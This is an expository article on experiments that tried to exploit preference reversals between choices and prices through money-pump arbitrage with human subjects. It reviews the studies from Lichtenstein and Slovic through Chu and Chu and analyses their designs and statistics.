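# Experiments that tried to money-pump preference reversals in human subjects

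## What a preference reversal is and how trades turn it into a loss

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported this pattern in three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Other researchers have since reproduced it many times, with both imaginary and real stakes.

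Preference reversals mattered to economists for two reasons. Standard economic theory assumes that a person has a single ranking of the options, and that choices and prices both reveal it. Also, a person whose choices and prices disagree seems easy to exploit. A trader who uses only that person's stated prices and choices can lead them through a series of trades that leaves them where they started, but with less money. This is called a money pump. It began as an argument about rationality, and few people have tested it on human subjects. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did so in 1985, in sessions with and without the trades, and Chu and Chu followed in 1990.

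### Two bets and two questions

Nearly all the experiments use pairs of bets built to the same plan. The P-bet gives a high chance of a modest sum, and the $-bet a low chance of a larger one. The experimenter sets the numbers so that the two have about the same expected value, which is what a bet would pay per play, on average, if someone played it over and over. One much-used pair comes in thirty-sixths, so that a roulette wheel can settle it:

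- P-bet: a 35/36 chance to win $4 and a 1/36 chance to lose $1.
- $-bet: an 11/36 chance to win $16 and a 25/36 chance to lose $1.50.

The expected value of the P-bet is (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $139/36, or about $3.86. For the $-bet it is (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $138.50/36, or about $3.85. A player who cared only about the long-run average would be almost indifferent between them. The bets differ much more in risk. The standard deviation, which measures how far results scatter around the average, is about 82 cents for the P-bet and a little over $8 for the $-bet. A cautious person might well prefer the P-bet and someone who enjoys a long shot the $-bet, and neither would be making a mistake. The theory requires only that each person prefer the same bet however the question is put. Economists call this assumption procedure invariance. In *Preference Reversal*, a review of the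 early experiments, Braga (2003) treats it as essential to any theory of rational choice.

The experiments measure preferences between bets with two tasks. In the choice task, the subject sees a pair of bets and says which one she would rather play. Honest answers are easy to get because the experimenter can let her play the bet she chose. In the pricing task, she sees one bet at a time, imagines that she owns it, and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. Honest answers are harder to get in this task because sellers habitually ask for more than they would take.

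The usual remedy is the BDM procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The subject states her minimum selling price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random, for instance by spinning the roulette wheel. If the offer is at least her price, she sells the bet and receives the full offer, even if it is more than she asked. If the offer is lower, she keeps the bet and plays it.

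Her price has no influence on the offer. All it does is settle which offers she accepts, so her best policy is to accept exactly those she prefers to the bet. Take a subject for whom playing the P-bet is worth exactly $3, and suppose she asks for $3.50. An offer of $3.20 comes up, she keeps the bet, and she has passed up 20 cents. Or suppose she asks for $2.50 and the offer is $2.70: now she has sold for $2.70 something worth $3 to her. Offers outside those gaps lead to the same result as an honest answer would. So misstating the value in either direction can hurt her and can never help. (The argument needs one further assumption, the independence axiom of expected utility theory, roughly that a preference between two lotteries ignores whatever the two have in common. Braga remarks that this apparently escaped everyone for over a decade.)

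The financial incentive to price honestly is weak, though. Suppose the offers run evenly from nothing to $9.99, and a subject who values the $-bet at $4 prices it at $5. She loses only when the offer falls between those two figures, about one time in ten, and then she loses 50 cents on average, so her expected loss is 5 cents. Many experimenters also pay out on just one decision, drawn at random from the whole session. With 18 decisions, her expected loss drops below a third of a cent. The economist Glenn Harrison made this complaint in 1994, putting the average cost of inconsistency in one earlier experiment at 0.64 cents per decision. Braga answers that nobody can observe a subject's true values, so the real cost may be a good deal higher than Harrison's figure. He also suspects that subjects do not notice the cost at all. Both points make a money pump more interesting, because with a pump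 the same mistake visibly costs dollars.

### What people answer

In a standard reversal, the subject chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher, while in a non-standard reversal she chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic were looking for the standard kind. In earlier work they had noticed that people's choices between gambles followed the probabilities, while their prices followed the amounts to win, and so they built pairs that set the two against each other. In their first experiment 173 male undergraduates made their choices, did about an hour of other work, and then named minimum selling prices for the bets one at a time. The stakes were imaginary. The bets were close cousins of the pair above: one P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4, and its partner a 33% chance of winning $16. Six pairs with no bet in common yielded 1,038 answers, which Berg, Dickhaut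 and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, lay out as counts:

| | P-bet priced higher | $-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet chosen | 88 | 441 |
| $-bet chosen | 32 | 477 |

That makes 473 reversals, or 45.6% of all answers, and 441 of them are standard. The choices split almost evenly, with 529 for the P-bet and 509 for the $-bet, but the students priced the $-bet higher 918 times out of 1,038. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet. They don't seem to have been picking at random between bets they cared little about. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average rating for chosen P-bets was 3.10 when they later priced the $-bet higher and 3.06 when they didn't.

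The reversals come mostly from overpricing the $-bet. On average the students priced P-bets 7 cents below expected value and $-bets $3.56 above it, though no bet in the experiment had an expected value of more than $4.45. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. This matters little for a P-bet with a $4 prize, because $4 is already close to the right price, but a $16 prize needs a much larger adjustment. A choice between two bets supplies no such starting point. In a later experiment, one student defended his price for a $-bet by saying it was less than half of the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

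That later experiment, the third in the paper, was much more careful. Only 14 students took part, but they played for money under the BDM procedure. They made every choice and set every price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the final one. Standard reversals still made up 32.1% of the answers, compared with 4.8% for non-standard ones.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), published in a journal the following year, describes the next test, held on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game for anyone willing to play with their own money. The 44 people who finished at least one game included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Players were fairly cautious about the stakes. Chips could be worth up to $5, but nobody went above 25 cents in the completed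 games, although one player lost $82.75. On favourable bets, players chose the P-bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $-bet higher. They chose the $-bet 255 times, and only 25 of those choices led to a non-standard reversal, in which they priced the P-bet higher.

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, the mirror images of the good ones. Players offered too much to get rid of the $-bets, which carried large losses, often after choosing those same bets over the P-bets. This rules out the explanation that people put high prices on favourable $-bets because they would rather play than sell, since that motive would make them pay too little to get rid of a bad bet.

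Economists remained suspicious, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments they had designed "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that imaginary stakes, or points with an unknown exchange rate, gave people no reason to think; that winnings during a session changed people's appetite for risk; and that the words "selling price" made people haggle out of habit. They used the same pairs of bets, paid one group a flat $7, and had another play one randomly drawn decision for real money. Reversals followed 56% of P-bet choices in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group playing for money. Braga points out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because subjects playing for money chose the P-bet less often; as a share of all answers, standard reversals were slightly less common in that group, at 26.4% against 29.0%. A further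 experiment avoided the language of selling and asked for the sum that would leave subjects indifferent between the money and the bet. This also made little difference, and Grether and Plott conceded that the phenomenon was real.

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), subjects again favoured the safer bet when choosing between bets and the riskier one when putting a value on each, and a similar pattern appeared with sooner and later payments. Researchers still dispute how much of the effect is due to random error. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments. In most of them, they could not rule out that subjects had stable preferences and answered with some random error.

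### The cycle of trades

Suppose a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. This is a standard reversal, and its size, the difference between the two prices, is $2. She starts with $10, and the experimenter owns both bets.

| Trade | Answer it relies on | What she holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (before trading) | | $10 |
| He sells her the $-bet for $5 | She priced the $-bet at $5 | The $-bet and $5 |
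| He gives her the P-bet in exchange for the $-bet | She chose the P-bet over the $-bet | The P-bet and $5 |
| He buys the P-bet from her for $3 | She priced the P-bet at $3 | $8 |

She again has no bet, as at the start, but she has $2 less. The experimenter has taken no risk because neither bet has been played, and his profit can be calculated without the odds or prizes. Each run through the cycle, called a round of arbitrage, always earns him the price of the $-bet minus the price of the P-bet. He owns both bets again, so if she stands by her answers, he can repeat the trades and take her from $8 to $6.

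A subject who prices the $-bet at $5 is indifferent between the bet and $5, so she may see no reason to trade at that price. The experimenter can instead charge her $4.99 for the $-bet and pay her $3.01 for the P-bet. Every trade then looks like an improvement by her own stated standards, and he still makes $1.98.

To exploit a non-standard reversal, he runs the cycle in the opposite direction. He sells her the P-bet, swaps it for the $-bet and buys the $-bet back. He usually makes less this way, because no sensible person pays more than $4 for a bet that can pay at most $4, whereas the price of the $-bet can rise towards $16.

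Lichtenstein and Slovic described the cycle in a footnote to their 1971 paper. They used it only to persuade subjects and took no money with it. After the third experiment, they interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their contradictory answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little prodding, and three more did so only after hearing how the money pump would work on them. The last two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

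### What each trade takes for granted

The arithmetic is trivial, and the interesting question is whether a real person would go through with the trades.

The sale of the $-bet to the subject is the least certain of these trades. In the pricing task, she states the lowest price at which she would *sell* a bet she owns, and the experimenter then assumes she would *buy* it at that price. But people commonly want more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for the highest price they would pay for each bet. Those buying prices averaged 4 cents below expected value for the $-bets, whereas the selling prices in the first experiment had averaged $3.56 above it. The gap is very large, but the two experiments used different bets and different students, so one cannot attribute all of it to buying versus selling. Standard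 reversals fell from 42.5% of answers in the first experiment to 27.1% in the second, while non-standard ones rose from 3.1% to 12.7%. If the subject in the example would sell the $-bet for $5 but pay no more than $2.80 for it, the experimenter has no profitable cycle to offer her.

Starting at another point in the cycle does not avoid this problem. Suppose he gives her the $-bet. She swaps it for the P-bet, sells that for $3, and is $3 up. To close the cycle she has to buy the $-bet back, so the result again depends on the price she would pay. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves mention a more technical difficulty with buying prices. When someone pays for a bet, every possible outcome falls by the price, and under expected utility theory a person can rank the reduced bets differently from the originals. A reversal between choices and buying prices therefore need not be inconsistent.

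Grether and Plott reworded the question to ask for the sum at which someone is indifferent between the money and the bet. That sum is closer to a price at which the person would either buy or sell the bet, and reversals were about as common with this wording, which gives the money pump some support.

The swap in the middle assumes that she still prefers the P-bet once she owns the $-bet. She chose between two bets she didn't own, and some people are reluctant to give up what they have. I don't think this is a fatal problem for the experimenter, since the strength ratings suggest that most of the choices were more than faint leanings. It is much safer to assume that she will sell the P-bet to the experimenter at her stated price, because the pricing task asked her about exactly that kind of sale.

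Her answers must also stay the same throughout the trades, and she must judge each trade separately, without adding up what the series is costing her. The interviews give some reason to doubt that answers are this stable, since nine of the eleven students changed one under pressure. An experimenter can avoid the problem by making the answers binding in advance, but a loss then shows that her answers were exploitable, which is a weaker finding than that she would knowingly accept each trade.

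### A clash between two ways of asking

The textbook money pump works on someone whose choices form a cycle: she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a little for each swap. The answers of the subject with the $3 and $5 prices seem to form a cycle too: she takes the P-bet over the $-bet, values the $-bet at $5, prefers $5 to $3, and values the P-bet at $3. But two of those answers are prices, so her choices may be consistent with each other and only a price may fail to match them. In that case procedure invariance fails, but her choices don't form a cycle.

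Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these cases apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They added a sum of cash, fixed beforehand, and had subjects choose between the cash and each bet. The method works for standard reversals in which the cash lies between the two stated prices. Let it be $4 in the example. Her two extra choices can then come out in four ways:

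- She takes the $-bet over $4, and $4 over the P-bet. Since she also takes the P-bet over the $-bet, her choices really do run in a circle.
- She takes $4 over either bet. She had priced the $-bet at $5 and now turns it down for $4, so she had overpriced it.
- She takes either bet over $4. She had priced the P-bet at $3 and now prefers it to $4, so she had underpriced it.
- She takes the P-bet over $4, and $4 over the $-bet. Both prices were off.

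Among the 620 reversals they could diagnose this way, 10% were circular choices and 65.5% came from overpricing the $-bet alone. The other 24.5% involved an underpriced P-bet, with or without an overpriced $-bet.

A subject from the 65.5% would refuse the experimenter's opening trade if he offered it as a plain choice between keeping her $5 and giving it up for the $-bet, since she prefers even $4 to that bet. He gets his $2 only by holding her to a price she gave in answer to a different kind of question. With a subject from the 10%, he could run a pump on choices alone by selling her the $-bet for $4, swapping it for the P-bet, and buying the P-bet back for $4. But his profit would then be whatever small charge she would accept on each trade, regardless of the $2 difference between her stated prices.

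The diagnosis leaves out every reversal in which both prices fall on the same side of the cash sum, and that was nearly half of them. It also can't detect overpricing of the P-bet, because it covers only cases where the P-bet's price is below the cash sum. Loomes and Pogrebna, in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, used a different approach that allows for people choosing differently when they face the same choice again. They too conclude that circular choices are not the main cause, and that choosing and valuing seem to involve very different mental processes. In their data, people overpriced both kinds of bet relative to their own choices, the $-bet by far more. If that holds generally, the experimenter also overpays when he buys the P-bet back, and his $2 gain is the large overpricing of the $-bet minus the small overpricing of the P-bet.

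## Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien: two runs with and without arbitrage

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out the trades that Lichtenstein and Slovic had only described. To test how arbitrage and experience affect preference reversals, they took every subject through the same set of bets twice and traded with only some subjects between the two runs. Braga describes the design and reproduces the main results.

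### Eighteen tasks, done twice

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien modelled their experiment on the real-money version of Grether and Plott's. Each subject faced six pairs of bets with expected values between $1 and $4. She chose one bet from each pair and priced all twelve bets one at a time. In experiments of this type, Berg and colleagues explain in their 2013 paper, the subject usually makes three of the choices, then sets the twelve prices, then makes the other three choices. After all eighteen tasks, the experimenter drew one at random and played it out for real. The subject then did an identical second run.

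That was the whole of the no-arbitrage treatment. It shows how far people's answers change when they simply do the tasks again.

In the arbitrage treatment, the experimenters told subjects that either side could make any transaction with the other that was consistent with the subject's answers, but did not mention a money pump. After a subject finished the eighteen tasks, the experimenter put her through one round of arbitrage, with real money, for each pair on which she had reversed. A subject who had chosen the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 went from a $7 stake to $5. After the arbitrage, the experimenter played out one of her decisions and started the second run.

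This made an inconsistent answer far more expensive. Suppose the P-bet really is worth $3 to her. She prefers it to the $-bet, so the $-bet is worth at most $3 to her, and she has overpriced it by at least $2. Under the BDM procedure alone, a $2 overstatement costs her about 1.1 cents on average, because it matters only if this is the one task in eighteen that counts and the offer falls between $3 and $5. With arbitrage, she is certain to lose $2 and sees the loss happen.

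The pricing question was a problem because the BDM procedure asks for a selling price, but in the arbitrage treatment a subject might also have to buy at that price. Someone who would sell the $-bet for no less than $5 and buy it for no more than $2.80 has no good answer. If she says $5, the experimenter may make her buy it for $5. If she says $2.80 and an offer of $3.50 comes up, she has to sell a bet she would rather keep. A rational subject might therefore ignore the instruction, and any change in her prices would then be a reaction to a badly posed question.

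To deal with this, Berg and colleagues added two treatments, one with arbitrage and one without, in which the pricing scheme gave no conflicting instructions. The results were much the same under both schemes, and Braga pools them. The BDM wording is therefore unlikely to have produced the results, but they don't show that subjects would have willingly paid their stated prices, because nobody in the arbitrage treatments could refuse a trade.

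### What subjects lost

| | Without arbitrage | With arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reversals per subject, first run | 1.89 | 2.42 |
| Average number of reversals per subject, second run | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Average size of a reversal, first run | $4.79 | $3.27 |
| Average size of a reversal, second run | $3.41 | $1.77 |

With six pairs per run, 2.42 reversals is a rate of about 40%, and 1.60 is about 27%. The reversals were also large relative to the bets. In the no-arbitrage group's first run, the average gap between the two prices was greater than the expected value of any bet in the experiment.

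Multiplying the number of reversals by their size gives a rough estimate of each subject's loss to the money pump. The estimate is 2.42 × $3.27, or about $7.91, for the first run and 1.60 × $1.77, or about $2.83, for the second. The first figure is more than the $7 stake. If that figure is roughly right, some subjects must have owed money by the end of the first run, unless they won it back on the decision played out for real. Braga does not say how the experimenters handled such cases.

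Whether the multiplication is exact depends on how the experimenters averaged the sizes. Suppose one subject has one reversal of $8 and another has three of $2 each, so they lose an average of $7. The mean size over all four reversals is $3.50, and multiplying it by the mean of two reversals per subject gives the correct $7. Averaging the sizes within each subject first ($8 and $2), and then across subjects, gives a mean size of $5 and a product of $10. This second method gives the wrong answer whenever people with more reversals tend to have smaller or larger ones. Braga's label for the column, the mean magnitude of reversals, fits either method.

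By the same calculation, a trader could have taken about $9.05 from the no-arbitrage group in the first run and $5.73 in the second. This amount fell by more than a third even though the group lost none of it.

### Did the trades cause the improvement?

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them, at least in the number of reversals they make. Reversals fell by 0.82 per subject in the arbitrage group and by only 0.21 in the group without arbitrage. He calls this the main finding of the study, "if unsurprising".

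The two groups' different starting points complicate the comparison. The arbitrage group began with 0.53 more reversals per subject than the other group and finished with 0.08 fewer, so most of its extra improvement was catching up. Some catching up would be expected even if the trades did nothing, because a group that scores unusually high once, partly by chance, tends to score closer to normal the next time. This is called regression to the mean.

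How much of the improvement this explains depends on *k*, the share of the 0.53 gap that would have lasted without any trades. With practice alone, the arbitrage group would have made 1.68 + 0.53*k* reversals per subject in the second run. It made 1.60, so arbitrage removed 0.08 + 0.53*k*. That is 0.61 reversals per subject if the gap reflected a lasting difference between the people in the two groups (*k* = 1), and 0.08, or one reversal for every twelve or thirteen subjects, if the gap was pure chance (*k* = 0). Braga gives no sample sizes or significance tests with these means, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer to the truth.

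Earlier experiments suggest that chance could plausibly explain why the two groups started at different levels. In Grether and Plott's group playing for money, reversals of both kinds made up 34.8% of the answers, equivalent to about 2.1 in six pairs. The arbitrage group started above that level and the no-arbitrage group below it.

A 1982 experiment without a money pump offers a comparison. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had their subjects do two full runs of choices and prices, and played out one decision for real after the first. In one of their groups, reversals fell from 38.1% of answers to 26.6%. Over six pairs, that would be a fall from 2.3 reversals to 1.6, almost exactly what happened in the arbitrage group three years later. The three economists judged that experience had made no statistically significant difference, but they measured standard reversals as a share of P-bet choices,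 and by that measure the fall was smaller. They also paid subjects differently, having them compete for shares of a fixed pot of 2,000 Swiss francs, so this group isn't a clean control for the 1985 experiment. Its results do show that a fall of this size can happen without anyone losing money to a trader.

The size of the reversals, however, fell by nearly the same dollar amount between the two runs in both groups, $1.38 without arbitrage and $1.50 with it. The percentage fall was larger with arbitrage, 46% against 29%, but that group's reversals were already $1.52 smaller in the first run, before the experimenter had traded with anyone.

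If that early difference in size was due to chance, regression to the mean should have brought the arbitrage group's reversals back up towards the others' in the second run. They stayed much smaller, which would then be evidence that the trades had an effect. If the difference was a lasting one, the trades added only about 12 cents to it. Chance differences between the groups would therefore strengthen the evidence on the size of reversals and weaken the evidence on their number, while lasting differences would do the opposite.

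The number and size of reversals together determine how much money a trader could have taken from each subject in the second run. In the arbitrage group, this was $2.83. If the groups' starting differences in number and size were both due to chance, practice alone would have left the arbitrage group exposed to a loss of about $5.73 per subject, the same as the other group. If both differences were permanent, the figure would have been about $4.18. On either assumption, the trades reduced the potential loss by a fair amount. Their effect is smallest if the difference in number was due to chance and the difference in size was permanent. Practice alone would then have reduced the potential loss to about $3.18, and the trades would have reduced it by another 35 cents.

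That mixed case is plausible because the two groups had heard different instructions. Subjects in the arbitrage treatment knew from the start that the experimenter might make them trade at the prices they named. This warning could easily have led them to name lower prices for the $-bets in both runs, making their reversals smaller. The smaller reversals would then be an effect of the arbitrage treatment, but they would come from the threat of trades rather than the experience of losing.

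Braga finds the first run puzzling. If subjects had worried about having to buy bets at their own prices, one would expect them to make fewer reversals as well as smaller ones, but they made more. He offers a possible explanation. Suppose a subject prefers the $-bet and would normally price it at $5 and the P-bet at $3, which is consistent. Afraid of having to pay $5 for the $-bet, she cuts its price to $2, creating a non-standard reversal of only $1. Enough subjects like her would produce the observed increase in the number of reversals and decrease in their average size. Some of the later fall in reversals might then have come from subjects getting over their reaction to the instructions. Braga adds that the published data are too limited to test this idea.

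The pump also made people poorer, which brought back the worry about changing attitudes to risk that Grether and Plott had designed their experiment to avoid. Subjects in the arbitrage treatment began the second run after losing perhaps $8. Such a loss could make them more cautious and lower their prices for the $-bets, whether or not they understood that their own contradictions had caused it. The experiment had no group that lost a similar amount for an unrelated reason, so it could not separate the effect of losing money from the effect of understanding why.

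### Which reversals went away

Berg and colleagues concentrated on the total number of reversals and separated standard from non-standard ones only for the treatment that used the BDM procedure without arbitrage, so it is unclear which kind arbitrage reduced. Standard reversals come mostly from overpricing the $-bet, so a fall mainly in those would suggest that subjects had corrected that mistake. An equal fall in both kinds would suggest that they were taking more care in general.

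The total number of reversals is the right measure for a trader, who earns the difference between the prices whichever way the reversal goes, but it is a poor guide to the subject's thinking. Braga argues that the real challenge to economic theory is the excess of standard over non-standard reversals, since people with stable preferences who sometimes made mistakes would still produce some reversals in both directions. Two of the 1985 experimenters later studied the role of error. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) found that real incentives hardly change the overall rate of reversals but do change their pattern.

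Reversals are broken down by type only for the treatment without arbitrage. In the first run, subjects priced the $-bet higher after 51% of their P-bet choices, and priced the P-bet higher after 24% of their $-bet choices. In the second run, these figures were 58% and 16%, so practice without arbitrage made the answers more lopsided. In the 1982 experiment, practice had the opposite effect, measured as a share of all answers. Standard reversals fell from 32.5% to 18.2%, while non-standard ones rose slightly, from 5.6% to 8.4%. Without the same breakdown for the arbitrage treatments, we can't tell which of these patterns, if either, the subjects who lost money followed.

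### Two opposite uses of one experiment

People have cited the experiment as proof that preference reversals survive arbitrage and also that arbitrage reduces them. The two claims are compatible, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

Preference reversals persisted after subjects had lost real money on every pair they had reversed. When they faced the same tasks again, they still contradicted themselves on more than a quarter of the pairs. This finding doesn't depend on a comparison with another group, and it counts against the idea that losing money once is enough to make most people consistent.

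The claim that arbitrage reduced reversals depends on the comparison between the groups, so it shares that comparison's problems. The evidence is weakest for the number of reversals, the figure Braga relies on, and somewhat stronger for the amount of money at risk. Economists often treat experiments of this type as evidence of learning. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite money-pump experiments as part of the evidence that reversals fade with experience, and describe several, starting with Chu and Chu's. They also doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from such results, since hardly anyone there loses money within minutes of giving an inconsistent answer.

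The finding that reversals survived arbitrage is also limited. The experimenters put each reversed pair through the cycle only once per run, after all eighteen tasks, when subjects might no longer remember why they had priced a particular bet as they did. The experiment ended after the second run, so it couldn't show what subjects would have learned from their second set of losses.

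## Chu and Chu: repeating the trades until subjects stopped losing

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded with subjects at once, whereas the 1985 experimenters had waited until the end of a run. They kept trading on the same pair until the subject's answers agreed. No subject played a bet or sold one through the BDM procedure, so in Braga's words, all that was left was the money pump. Braga's review is the source of the counts below.

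Each subject saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet she preferred and named a "fair" price for each. She knew she would have to make any trade consistent with her answers. Suppose she prefers the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. The experimenter runs the cycle of trades once, she loses $2, and he shows her the same pair again. This time she lowers the $-bet to $4.50, which is still above the P-bet, and loses another $1.50. On the third showing she prices the $-bet at $2.80. The experimenter can no longer profit from her answers, so they move on to the next pair. There were three pairs, and every round of arbitrage was for real money.

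A fair price should apply to buying as well as selling, which avoids the problem with the BDM wording in the 1985 experiment. As in that experiment, though, subjects couldn't refuse a trade.

### The results for 83 subjects

The counts form a tree. They cover each subject's first answers to each pair and leave out the repeats:

- 29 subjects reversed on the first pair.
  - 5 of these 29 reversed on the second pair.
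  - None of the 29 reversed on the third.
- 54 subjects did not reverse on the first pair.
  - 11 of these 54 reversed on the second pair, and 1 of those 11 reversed again on the third.
  - The other 43 had still not reversed after two pairs, and 6 of them did so on the third.

The number of reversals fell from 29 on the first pair to 16 on the second and 7 on the third. Of the 83 subjects, 37 never reversed or lost anything, 40 reversed on one pair, 6 reversed on two, and none reversed on all three.

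The reversal rate was 35% on the first pair, almost the same as Grether and Plott found among subjects playing for money. Warning people that they might have to trade on their answers evidently wasn't enough to make them consistent. By the third pair the rate was 8%, whereas subjects in the 1985 arbitrage treatments still reversed on about 27% of pairs in their second run. Chu and Chu gave their subjects much quicker feedback, which may explain the difference, but they also used fewer pairs and gave subjects nothing else to think about.

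Braga does not divide these reversals into standard and non-standard ones or report how much money subjects lost in the trades, so the losses can only be counted in rounds.

### How quickly subjects stopped losing on one pair

The 29 subjects who reversed on the first pair went through an average of 1.7 rounds of arbitrage before their answers became consistent. Braga, and Loomes and colleagues, both describe this as quick learning. The subjects did stop losing money quickly, but the average is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

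The 29 subjects averaged 1.7 rounds each, or about 49 rounds in total. They saw the same pair again after every round, so they gave about 49 repeat answers. Each subject finished with one consistent answer, so the other 20 or so were new reversals. Subjects who had just lost money on a pair reversed on it again about 41% of the time, compared with 35% of first answers across the whole group.

A subject who learned nothing and answered at random might toss one coin to pick a bet and another to decide which bet gets the higher price. Her answers would agree half the time, so if she reversed on her first try, she would need two more rounds on average to become consistent. That is not much more than the real subjects needed. It is also weak evidence of learning that everyone ended up consistent on each pair, since the experimenter kept repeating the pair until they did.

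There are two reasons not to dismiss the figure altogether. The 29 had already shown they were liable to reverse on this pair, so without losses they might have reversed again far more than 41% of the time. Some may also have been learning gradually, like the subject who went from $5 to $4.50. She cut the size of her reversal by a quarter but still counts as reversing.

### What carried over to new pairs

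Loomes and colleagues find it unsurprising that people stop losing when they face the same pair over and over, and more interesting that the lesson seemed to carry over to new pairs. The tree allows a comparison between subjects who had already been through the money pump and those who had not:

| Share reversing on | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with earlier losses | (none yet) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
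| Subjects without earlier losses | 29 of 83 (35%) | 11 of 54 (20%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| All subjects | 29 of 83 (35%) | 16 of 83 (19%) | 7 of 83 (8%) |

Earlier losses seem to have made almost no difference on the second pair. Subjects who had never lost money also improved with each pair, from 35% to 20% to 14%. If these figures are taken at face value, most of the improvement had little to do with the money pump.

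But the experimenters didn't assign the losses at random. A subject lost money only if she reversed, so the losses fell on the people most liable to reverse. If people differ much in how liable they are to reverse, the 29 should have done worse than the 54 on the second pair. In that case, the fact that they did about equally well could mean the trades helped them a good deal.

A hypothetical example shows how large this hidden effect could be. Suppose that 7 of the 83 subjects always reverse, 44 reverse half the time, 32 never do, and nobody learns. On the first pair, the 7 reverse along with 22 of the 44, which makes 29. The remaining 54 include 22 people who reverse half the time, and 11 of them reverse on the second pair. The remaining 43 include 11 such people, and on average 5.5 of them reverse on the third pair. These figures match the real counts for subjects without earlier losses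 (29, 11 and 6), but in the example the rate falls only because people who reverse leave the group.

For the subjects who had lost money, the same assumptions give very different numbers from the ones observed:

| Group | Pair | Expected reversals if nobody learned | Observed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 29 who reversed on the first pair | Second | 18 | 5 |
| The 29 who reversed on the first pair | Third | 18 | 0 |
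| The 11 who first reversed on the second pair | Third | 5.5 | 1 |

On this account, all of the improvement came from people who had been through the money pump, and it was very large. If instead everyone was equally likely to reverse at the start, then the 29 and the 54 are comparable groups, the trades had almost no effect on the second pair, and the subjects who lost nothing improved almost as much as those who lost money.

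The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment gives some evidence that people differ in how likely they are to reverse. Their students priced the $-bet higher after 83% of their P-bet choices, and chose the P-bet about three times each. If all of them had been equally likely to reverse, roughly 60% would have done so every time they chose the P-bet, but 73% did.

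On the third pair, the subjects with earlier losses reversed less often, with 1 reversal among 40 subjects against 6 among 43. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, if the seven reversals had fallen on the 83 subjects at random, at most one would have landed among the 40 about 6.6% of the time. Including equally or less likely gaps in the other direction raises the figure to 11%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and both depend heavily on single answers. With 2 reversals among the 40 and 5 among the 43, the first figure would have been 25%.

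The test assumes that the two groups would have reversed equally often without the trades. This probably biases it against finding an effect of the money pump, because the 40 had all reversed at least once and the 43 had answered consistently twice. One would expect the 40 to reverse more often, but they reversed less often, so the evidence that something had changed for them is stronger than the 6.6% suggests.

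Chu and Chu conclude that the learning effect is lasting. Their evidence is that it persisted when subjects moved on to the next two pairs. This does not show that subjects remained consistent even a week later.

### Losing money or simply answering again

Even if the experience changed these subjects, losing money may not have been the reason. Several other things came with the losses, and their effects can't be separated using the counts Braga gives. He describes no group that went through the same repetitions without arbitrage, as half of the treatments did in 1985. The paper's title mentions "simplified" as well as "marketlike" settings, so the paper may include comparisons that his short account leaves out.

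One of these is practice. Subjects who were consistent from the start answered the first pair once. Those who reversed answered it 2.7 times on average, once at the start and once after each of an average of 1.7 rounds, so they reached the second pair with more experience of the task as well as less money.

Being asked again also gave her a strong hint. When an experimenter asks a question, acts on the answer and then asks the same question again, most people will gather that their answer was somehow wrong. This may be enough to make them change it, since a little prodding was enough to change the answers of six of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed.

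A proper control group would have answered each pair again whenever they reversed, without any trades. A second group could have been told that their answers were inconsistent before trying again, also without trades. If both groups had improved as much as the subjects who lost money, the losses would have been unnecessary. If neither had improved, it would be hard to explain the results without the losses. The experimenters could also have randomly chosen which of the subjects who reversed went through the trades, to avoid comparing people who reverse with people who don't.

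The bets themselves may also help explain the fall from 29 to 16 to 7. Braga does not say whether everyone saw the three pairs in the same order. If they did, the last pair may have been one on which people seldom reverse. Reversal rates can vary greatly with the bets. When Glenn Harrison changed the bets in 1994 so that each P-bet had an expected value a dollar higher than its partner, reversals fell from 45% of answers to 10% without any arbitrage. Varying the order between subjects would have controlled for this. But the choice of bets can't explain why the subjects with earlier losses did better than the others on the third pair, because both groups would have faced the same bets.

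### Bets that nobody would play

Braga's main objection is that subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so how much they liked them didn't matter. Any consistent answers kept subjects out of the money pump, so all such answers were worth the same to them, whether or not the answers matched their preferences.

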